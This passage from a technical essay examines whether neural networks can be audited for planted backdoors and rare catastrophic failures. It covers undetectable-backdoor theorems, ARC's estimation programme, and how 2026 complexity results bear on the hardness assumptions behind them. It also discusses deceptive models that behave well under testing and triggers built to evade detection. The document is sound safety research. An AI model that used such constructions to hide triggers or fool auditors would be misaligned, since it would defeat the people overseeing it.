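|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), altered random numbers | Attacker, through the random numbers used in training | All weights and training data | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard | Deciding: infeasible |
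| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), digital signatures | Attacker, who alters any classifier | Queries only | Secure digital signatures exist | Deciding: infeasible |
| Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) | Attacker, through the random first layer | All weights, unlimited computing power | First layer compresses strongly | Deciding: nearly impossible |
| Christiano and colleagues, retraining and voting | Attacker, but the trigger is random | Full description and random examples, unlimited computing power | ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension) | Flagging: possible |
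| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | Attacker, but the trigger is random | Full description and random examples | Class has an efficient learner; ε is small enough | Flagging: possible efficiently |
| Christiano and colleagues, decision trees | Attacker, but the trigger is random | Full description | Uniform inputs; ε is small enough | Flagging: possible efficiently |
| Christiano and colleagues, general circuits | Attacker, but the trigger is random | Full description and random examples | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Flagging: infeasible |
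| Ball and colleagues | Attacker | Queries, but no access to weights | Cryptographic assumptions | Flagging with an outside filter: infeasible for some models |
| Kaneko | Attacker, through training labels | All weights and enough labelled triggers | Rule enters training only through labels | Reconstructing: possible efficiently if the attack works |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) | Attacker, who supplies any model that is accurate on average | Queries, plus clean examples for some methods | Correct answers follow a simple known pattern; inputs are uniform | Removing: possible efficiently |
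| Random sampling | Anyone | Queries | Test inputs resemble those in use; failures are recognisable | Bounding: possible, to within sampling error |

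## Whether a record of training makes trained networks tractable

Random sampling can estimate how often any network fails, even an obfuscated one, but it is far too slow for very rare failures. ARC hopes to do better by using a network's weights together with an explanation of how they work. A program would build each explanation while the network trained, so ARC would not have to find explanations for arbitrary weights.

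### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses an example to show what an explanation could add. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if its output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. But a few million runs are enough for a rough estimate of each condition's probability, and with 100 million runs for each condition, the product of the three estimates is typically within about 17% of the true value.

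The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always held together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A deceptive model might cause this, since if it decided to cause a catastrophe, it would make sure that all three conditions held. Sampling can't rule out such a connection at these probabilities, so we would have to use the model's structure to establish independence.

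ARC's general hypothesis is the matching sampling principle. Hilton describes it as the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. If sampling runs the network N times, the estimator is given the weights, an explanation about as long as the weights, and roughly the time that N runs take. Its squared error must be no larger than sampling's. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, this means that its estimates must never depend on assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour.

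Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only the first ten. It outputs 1 on 502 of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits, or 49%, and there is no pattern to which ones. It takes about 10,000 random samples to distinguish this from 50%. If the explanation includes the fact that only ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. With time for only 512 runs, it can check half of the settings and assume that half of the rest output 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. Because the gain can be this modest, the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

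The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many questions. The network receives a random context along with its ordinary input, the explanation must not depend on the context, and the estimator must be accurate on average over contexts.

This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of verification, because the estimator only has to match the accuracy of sampling, which doesn't solve 3-SAT. If only one assignment in 2¹⁰⁰ satisfies a formula, an estimate of zero is accurate enough unless the estimator's budget is enormous.

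### Explaining a network as it trains

An explanation may exist but be infeasible to find. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer accepts that cryptographic obfuscation could make a finished network hopeless to analyse in the worst case. ARC plans to avoid starting from the finished network.

In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a training program turns a random seed into weights. An explaining program receives the same seed, so it can follow the whole run, and it is allowed about as much time as training took. The estimator uses the weights and the explanation, and must match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts. This is an average-case guarantee for the samplable distribution that the training program defines. If explaining costs as much as training, developers spend twice as much, which ARC considers a small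 expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

The explaining program can be tailored to one training program, and it only has to explain weights that come with a record of their training. Suppose a training program multiplies two large random primes and stores only the product in the weights. Recovering the primes from the weights would be infeasible, but a program with a record of the multiplication can copy them from that record.

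Someone could normally get around a guarantee that averages over seeds by training many networks and keeping the worst. Here the selection counts as part of the training program, so the explaining program has access to it and can output that the chosen network is unusual. There may be no short proof of this, and the estimator has to accept the claim without one.

That is acceptable for a developer who runs both programs. It does little for a bank that buys a classifier from a firm it doesn't trust, because the firm could supply a false explanation. Getting the training record might not help the bank either. In one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm's altered random numbers pass every efficient test, so the bank would also need to know how the firm generated them.

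### Random networks, without running them

ARC has made the most progress on random networks, where there is no training to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a particular random network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any input.

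Their method, cumulant propagation, carries summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means of the nodes' values, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a joint normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one. The method uses simple algebra to compute how a weighted sum changes the cumulants. For the ReLUs, it uses polynomial approximations that are accurate for the values each node is likely to receive. It tracks cumulants up to some order K and drops most of the rest.

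For example, consider a network with ReLU activation σ whose input x follows a standard normal distribution. Two hidden nodes compute a = σ(x) and b = σ(−x), and the output is σ(a − b). Each hidden node has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A ReLU whose input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s has an average output of s/√(2π), or about 0.40 × s. If we treat a and b as uncorrelated, a − b has variance 0.68, and we estimate an average output of 0.33. But a and b have covariance −0.16, which raises the variance of a − b to 1.00 and the estimate to 0.40, the correct value.

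The method suits wide random networks because each node adds up many weakly related values, and such sums are close to normally distributed. Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. To reach a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and errors for which ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

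They also tested ReLU networks with 256 nodes per layer, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With four hidden layers, their algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, although greater width should restore its lead. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously optimised them for hardware.

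The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing the test. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. When the true probability is around two in a million, that many samples have only a 1% chance of including even one that passes. At that probability, the method's typical error was less than 30% of the true value. It still beat the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

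Random networks can be hard to learn from examples, or hard to find collisions in, even though their average outputs are easy to estimate. The tests on rare events were also easier for the method than a language model would be, because the inputs followed a known formula and the rare event was a single number crossing a threshold.

### Why the method fails after training

Gradient descent adjusts many weights together, so it can create a strong relationship among particular nodes that the method would drop. Changing a − b to a + b in the small example shows the effect. Since a + b is the distance of x from zero, it exceeds 3 with probability 0.27%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.013%, about 20 times too low, because its third- and higher-order cumulants are zero.

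ARC's three conditions show how much this could matter. Suppose any two of them hold together with probability 10⁻¹², as independence predicts, but whenever two hold, the third does too. All the pairwise correlations are zero, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would put the probability that all three hold at 10⁻¹⁸. The true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

Tracking the relationships among every group of nodes quickly becomes impractical as the groups get larger. A layer of 256 nodes has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. ARC therefore wants the explanation to name the relationships that matter, and wants a program to update it after each gradient step. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton compares the result on random networks to part of the base case of a proof by induction. Updating the explanation would be the inductive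 step, which he expects to be much harder.

Wu and colleagues found a hint of the problem when they trained a small network to imitate a random one by running gradient descent on their estimate of the error instead of on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable once the network was partly trained.

ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights stay random and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation may fail here because the trained weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead approximates the network with a polynomial in its inputs. The explanation lists statistics computed from the polynomial's coefficients, and ARC believes a program could learn these statistics alongside gradient descent. The estimator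 must then sum an infinite series built from the statistics. As of November 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster method for more moderate widths.

ARC's later statements do not report a solution. Its researchers wrote in comments on *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that they were studying sums of this kind as a problem in their own right and planned a contest for better estimation algorithms. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it in an estimate. He added that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

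Even very small trained networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger one that its researchers studied in depth has 432, and they have not fully understood it.

The explanation could be a compressed description of the weights, which Winer describes as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. Even if a trained network would be very unusual among random networks, it might be a typical draw from some more structured distribution. If the explanation described that distribution, the estimator could use a method that works for typical draws from it.

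ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a model might begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights. For example, someone could try about a million random settings of the weights until the function's output starts with 20 zeros, and those zeros could change how the model behaves. The weights would still look random, so a compressed description of them would miss the zeros. ARC suggests compressing the function's output instead, but then the explaining program has to identify which intermediate results to compress.

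### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is confident that explanations exist partly because of an idea from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output.

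The circuits take 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about a thousand of these would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance of none doing so would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has this property, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

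According to the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice of polynomial length, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable. Given a formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that reads the first n bits of its input as an assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the circuit leaves the input unchanged, and otherwise it flips the last n bits. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones, so the circuit has the property. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the circuit doesn't have it.

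If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short, easily checked proof. Most theorists doubt this. ARC's version is much weaker, because the verifier may accept circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits.

The verifier needs this freedom because some circuits have the property by chance. Among circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n without any structure, about 37% have it, and there may be no short way to tell these from the rest. The verifier has to accept the ones with the property, so it will presumably accept some without it. Its acceptance is therefore evidence that the property is plausible, but not a proof. It could wrongly accept a circuit designed to fool it.

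ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, is sceptical of a similar conjecture for neural networks. He suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be completely inscrutable.

### Finding the explanation

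Even if every network has a short explanation, watching the training might not be enough to find it. Aaronson proposed a possible obstacle when Eric Neyman of ARC asked whether a short digest of a training run would be as useful as the full record for working out properties of the trained model.

Aaronson's example represents the training record by a very long number x and the trained model by bˣ modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. If N = 33, b = 2 and x = 1,234,567, the model is 29. Someone with the full record can quickly compute other powers, such as 5ˣ modulo 33, which is 14. The last digit of x would be enough of a digest of the record, because powers modulo 33 repeat every 10 steps (for bases that share no factor with 33). But we know this only because we can factor 33. For a large N, nobody knows how to find a useful short digest without the primes, even given x.

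This example suggests that a complete training record may be useful even when no efficient program can shorten it into an explanation. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because it isn't a neural network and doesn't concern average outputs.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises more practical objections. Some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and an explanation of the network has to take the pattern as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the explanation can miss deception. He saw no principled way to decide which patterns an explanation may take as given.

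He also worries that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A program that looks for the best explanation might try to rediscover Newton's theory and run out of time before it reached anything relevant to deception. The problem gets worse when a model uses a search engine or works with people, because its success then depends on things outside its weights. Developers also do much of the training before they know which safety questions they will ask, so the explanation would have to be general enough to answer those questions later.

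ARC gave a more definite answer in 2026. It now expects to explain everything within a purely computational system, so it no longer needs to decide which parts deserve an explanation. A single explanation about as large as the network would capture the network's structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer. Facts about the world would come from data, with a preference for simple ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not adopt it as a basic assumption. This answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but it makes the first step even more ambitious, since ARC would have to explain a whole trained network and has not yet done so for a network with 432 parameters.

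Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works at about zero, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) separates two claims that the plan depends on. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. "Train and explain" requires that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of August 2026.

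## Which hardness assumptions still stand after the results of 2026

ARC hopes to get around the hardness theorems. The theorems would also lose their force if the assumptions behind them turned out to be false, and several assumptions that theorists had relied on for decades fell in October 2026. The main theorems about networks rest on other ones:

| Theorem about networks | What it assumes |
|---|---|
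| No efficient algorithm verifies every network | P ≠ NP |
| Networks with random weights are hard to learn | Random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute |
| Intersections of half-spaces are hard to learn | Lattice problems are hard |
| Colliding inputs are hard to find behind a random first layer | Lattice problems are hard |
| Altered random numbers can plant an undetectable backdoor | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
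| Digital signatures can hide a backdoor from anyone without the weights | Secure digital signatures exist |
| No efficient defender can flag triggers in general circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

As of 5 December 2026, nobody has announced a refutation of any of these assumptions. The main assumption refuted was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about 3-SAT. Some results about how fast we can train, verify and run networks depended on it.

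### The refutation

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The strong version (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has k variables. It states that no single ε > 0 is small enough for algorithms to solve k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n) for every k. If SETH holds, no algorithm for large k is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

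An OpenAI model found an algorithm that, for every fixed k, counts a formula's satisfying assignments in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

apart from polynomial factors. The multiplier of n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this eventually beats 2^(cn) for every c, and ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that SETH falls with it, because SETH implies ETH.

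One version of the algorithm works by changing the formula until it splits into independent parts. Dias and Lima (2026) illustrate this in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* with the clauses (a ∨ b) and (b ∨ c), which share b and have five satisfying assignments. If we replace b in the second clause with (1 − T)b + Tc, the number of satisfying assignments becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so we can count the two parts separately and get 3 × 1 = 3. If we also know that the slope is −2, we can work back to T = 0 and recover the answer, 5. For large formulas, it is hard to find enough points where the formula splits and to compute the slopes there efficiently.

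Anthropic found a refutation of ETH independently of OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirmed that its formal statement expresses the intended result. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had also produced an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

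### How little it speeds up

The O in the running time hides a constant. If that constant is 1 and n = 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰ variables), the exponent is about 0.66n with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.51n with the natural logarithms that OpenAI's paper uses. PPSZ, an older randomised algorithm, solves 3-SAT in about 2^(0.39n) steps, so the new bound would be worse even for a formula that large.

A constant of 1 is also optimistic. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before the general bound beats trying every assignment:

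| Hidden constant | Variables needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10³² |
| 3 | 10¹²⁶ |
| 10 | 10³⁵¹⁷ |

They then worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider examined the algorithm's rules for choosing its steps and found that it performs an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

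Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm behind the refutation will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical SAT solvers use. If he is right, the refutation doesn't give auditors a faster way to verify a network.

### Why NP-hardness survives

The NP-hardness of verification does not depend on ETH. P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a polynomial-time verifier, and the new algorithm's running time is far from polynomial. For a million variables, n³ is about 2⁶⁰, while the new bound, with its constant set to 1, is about 2^706,000.

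The algorithm also doesn't automatically speed up other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Fortnow's example is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for n numbers still take about 2^(n/2) steps.

This matters for verification because we can turn Subset Sum into a small network. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 9. We use one input per number, with +1 for "include" and −1 for "leave out", and the function p from the first worked example, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at those two values. If the included numbers add up to 9, the others add up to 5, so 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ must equal 9 − 5 = 4. The network outputs

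p(x₁) + p(x₂) + p(x₃) − σ(3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ − 4) − σ(4 − 3x₁ − 5x₂ − 6x₃)

It reaches 3 only at (1, −1, 1), which selects 3 and 6. In general, n numbers need 4n + 2 ReLUs, so a verifier that ran in time subexponential in the number of ReLUs would solve Subset Sum in time subexponential in n. The refutation of ETH doesn't provide a Subset Sum algorithm that fast.

### Verification and training bounds that assumed ETH

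Under ETH, the reduction from 3-SAT also showed that verifying a network with N ReLUs takes exponential time in N in the worst case. That argument no longer works, but a slightly weaker one does if we assume the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to this hypothesis, which states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves all formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L.

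Brunner and colleagues prove that when a reduction increases the size of a problem by at most a constant factor, the lower bound carries over with the same small loss in the exponent. The reduction from satisfiability to network verification meets this condition because it uses 4n + m ReLUs for n variables and m clauses. So under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm verifies every network with N ReLUs in time 2^(N^(1−ε)). For a million ReLUs and ε = 0.01, that time is about 2^871,000.

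Other results concern networks with few inputs. A verifier can check such a network piece by piece, as with Agarwal's two-input network. But with d inputs and N ReLUs in one hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow roughly as Nᵈ, and five inputs and 1,000 ReLUs can give about eight trillion. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* showed that, under ETH, this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible method. Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier proved a similar result in 2022 for training networks with one hidden layer on low-dimensional data.

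Both claims of optimality have lost their support, so an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than d may exist. Both papers also prove a weaker kind of hardness, W[1]-hardness, which doesn't need ETH. If FPT ≠ W[1], it rules out running times such as 2ᵈ × N³, in which the power of N doesn't depend on d. That conjecture is weaker than ETH, and the new algorithms do not refute it.

### The lower bound for fast attention

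In a transformer, attention compares each token with every other, so a text of a million tokens needs about a trillion comparisons. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song found an approximation that avoids this and runs in nearly linear time if the numbers in attention's input are small enough. Assuming SETH, they also proved that once those numbers grow to about √log n for n tokens, no algorithm can compute an accurate approximation in time n^(2−ε) for any ε > 0.

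The fast algorithm is unaffected, but the lower bound now depends on a false assumption. This does not give us a faster algorithm for attention with large numbers, because the proof used attention to solve k-SAT and not the reverse.

We can recover part of the lower bound from a different hypothesis. We split a formula's variables into two halves. For each assignment to either half, we write a list with a 0 for each clause the assignment satisfies and a 1 for each clause it doesn't. An assignment to one half and an assignment to the other together satisfy the formula exactly when their lists have no 1 in the same place.

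In the four-clause formula from the first worked example, making x₁ and x₂ true gives the list (0, 1, 0, 0). Making x₃ false and x₄ true gives (0, 0, 0, 0). The two lists have no 1 in the same place, so the four values together satisfy every clause. If x₄ is false instead, the second list becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). Both lists now have a 1 in the second place, so the second clause fails.

We can use attention to check whether any pair of lists matches, meaning that they share no 1. Each list for one half of the variables becomes a token that attends to the lists for the other half, and each shared 1 lowers the attention score. Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so with a large enough scale and one extra token for comparison, we can tell from the output whether a match exists. With v variables, each half has 2^(v/2) assignments, so n is about 2^(v/2). An attention algorithm that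 took n^(2−ε) steps, times a polynomial in the length of the lists, would therefore solve the formula in about 2^((1−ε/2)v) steps.

Marek Cygan and colleagues hypothesised that this is impossible when clauses can have any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that the hypothesis is still open. If it is true, attention needs nearly quadratic time in the worst case for sufficiently long lists. The original lower bound was stronger because it covered lists with only about log n entries. Real transformers usually have lists much shorter than their texts, so the surviving bound is less relevant to them than the original.

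### Random formulas and one-way functions

The new algorithm can refute random K-SAT formulas, since it counts their solutions and would find none. But it takes far more than polynomial time, and Daniely and Vardi assumed only that no polynomial-time algorithm can refute them. So their theorem about networks with random weights still stands, though a theorem that assumed exponential hardness for random K-SAT would not.

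The assumption that one-way functions exist still stands for the same reason. To invert one with the new algorithm, we could write the function as a logical formula with a variable for every intermediate step. Suppose the secret key has 128 bits and the calculation has 10,000 steps. With a constant of 1, the algorithm's bound for 10,000 variables is about 2^7,300, while trying every key takes 2^128 attempts.

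### Lattices with and without structure

In late November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that affect some lattices but not others. In an unstructured system, a table of 256 by 256 random numbers has 65,536 separate entries. A structured system can generate the whole table from a single row of 256, which saves space but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers, use structured lattices.

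Anthropic's most prominent result is a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the attack's running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. This is quasi-polynomial, which is much faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial.

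The standards use n = 256, for which n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but the attack needs far more operations than that because the formula leaves out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says the attack has an advantage only for blocks much larger than those the standards use. CIRG still expects researchers to improve the attack.

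The 2026 results don't affect the lattice theorems about networks, which rest on problems for unstructured lattices. These theorems include the hardness of learning intersections of half-spaces, the collision theorem, and the lattice version of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoor. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attack on unstructured systems, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for those systems.

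The refutation of ETH had a small effect on lattice problems. CIRG mentions that researchers have used it to attack structured lattices on classical computers in slightly less than exponential time. The refutation also removed the basis for some lower bounds, such as one in *Mind the Gap?* for finding the lattice point approximately closest to a given target. Cryptography does not depend on that bound, because it needs the problem to be hard for much rougher approximations.

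### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They had told the US government and do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

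They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also gave no running times, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks are practical or how much they could improve.

This secrecy matters less than it might seem for most of the network theorems. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor needs some secure signature scheme, so an attacker could replace a broken one with another. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported weakening one candidate, HAWK, but this did not cast doubt on signatures in general. If factoring turned out to be easy, Christiano's example of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 would only need a different puzzle.

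Indistinguishability obfuscation has fewer alternatives. A well-known construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai relies partly on elliptic curves, which much of today's internet cryptography also uses. It is unclear from the statement whether the new weaknesses affect elliptic curves. If they do, the impossibility theorem for flagging triggers would still be valid, but there would be less reason to believe its assumption.

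### How far to trust an assumption

In the same month, Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two other long-standing conjectures about problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. One was that 3SUM, which asks whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, needs about n² steps. Williams solved it in about n^1.9992 steps.

William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, had explained about two years earlier why he trusted these conjectures less than P ≠ NP. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he notes that many people had failed to find faster algorithms for any of these problems. But a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would solve every problem in NP, while a faster one for 3SUM would help with only 15 to 20 equivalent problems. He finds P ≠ NP more convincing because of these wider consequences, although they don't prove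 it.

Some hardness assumptions have now been proved. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the unique games conjecture, on which many hardness-of-approximation results depended. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP. This implies that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, but it does not settle P versus NP.

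People who cite a conditional theorem as proof that inspection is impossible therefore have to defend its assumption. The refutation of ETH and the 3SUM hypothesis shows that decades without a better algorithm can be weak evidence that a problem is hard. But refuting an assumption doesn't by itself provide a way to inspect a network. If somebody refuted the lattice assumption behind an undetectable backdoor, an auditor would still need a detector fast enough to run on an actual network. A practical attack on lattices could also help attackers, since it might let them find colliding inputs in honestly trained networks, where such inputs are currently infeasible to find.
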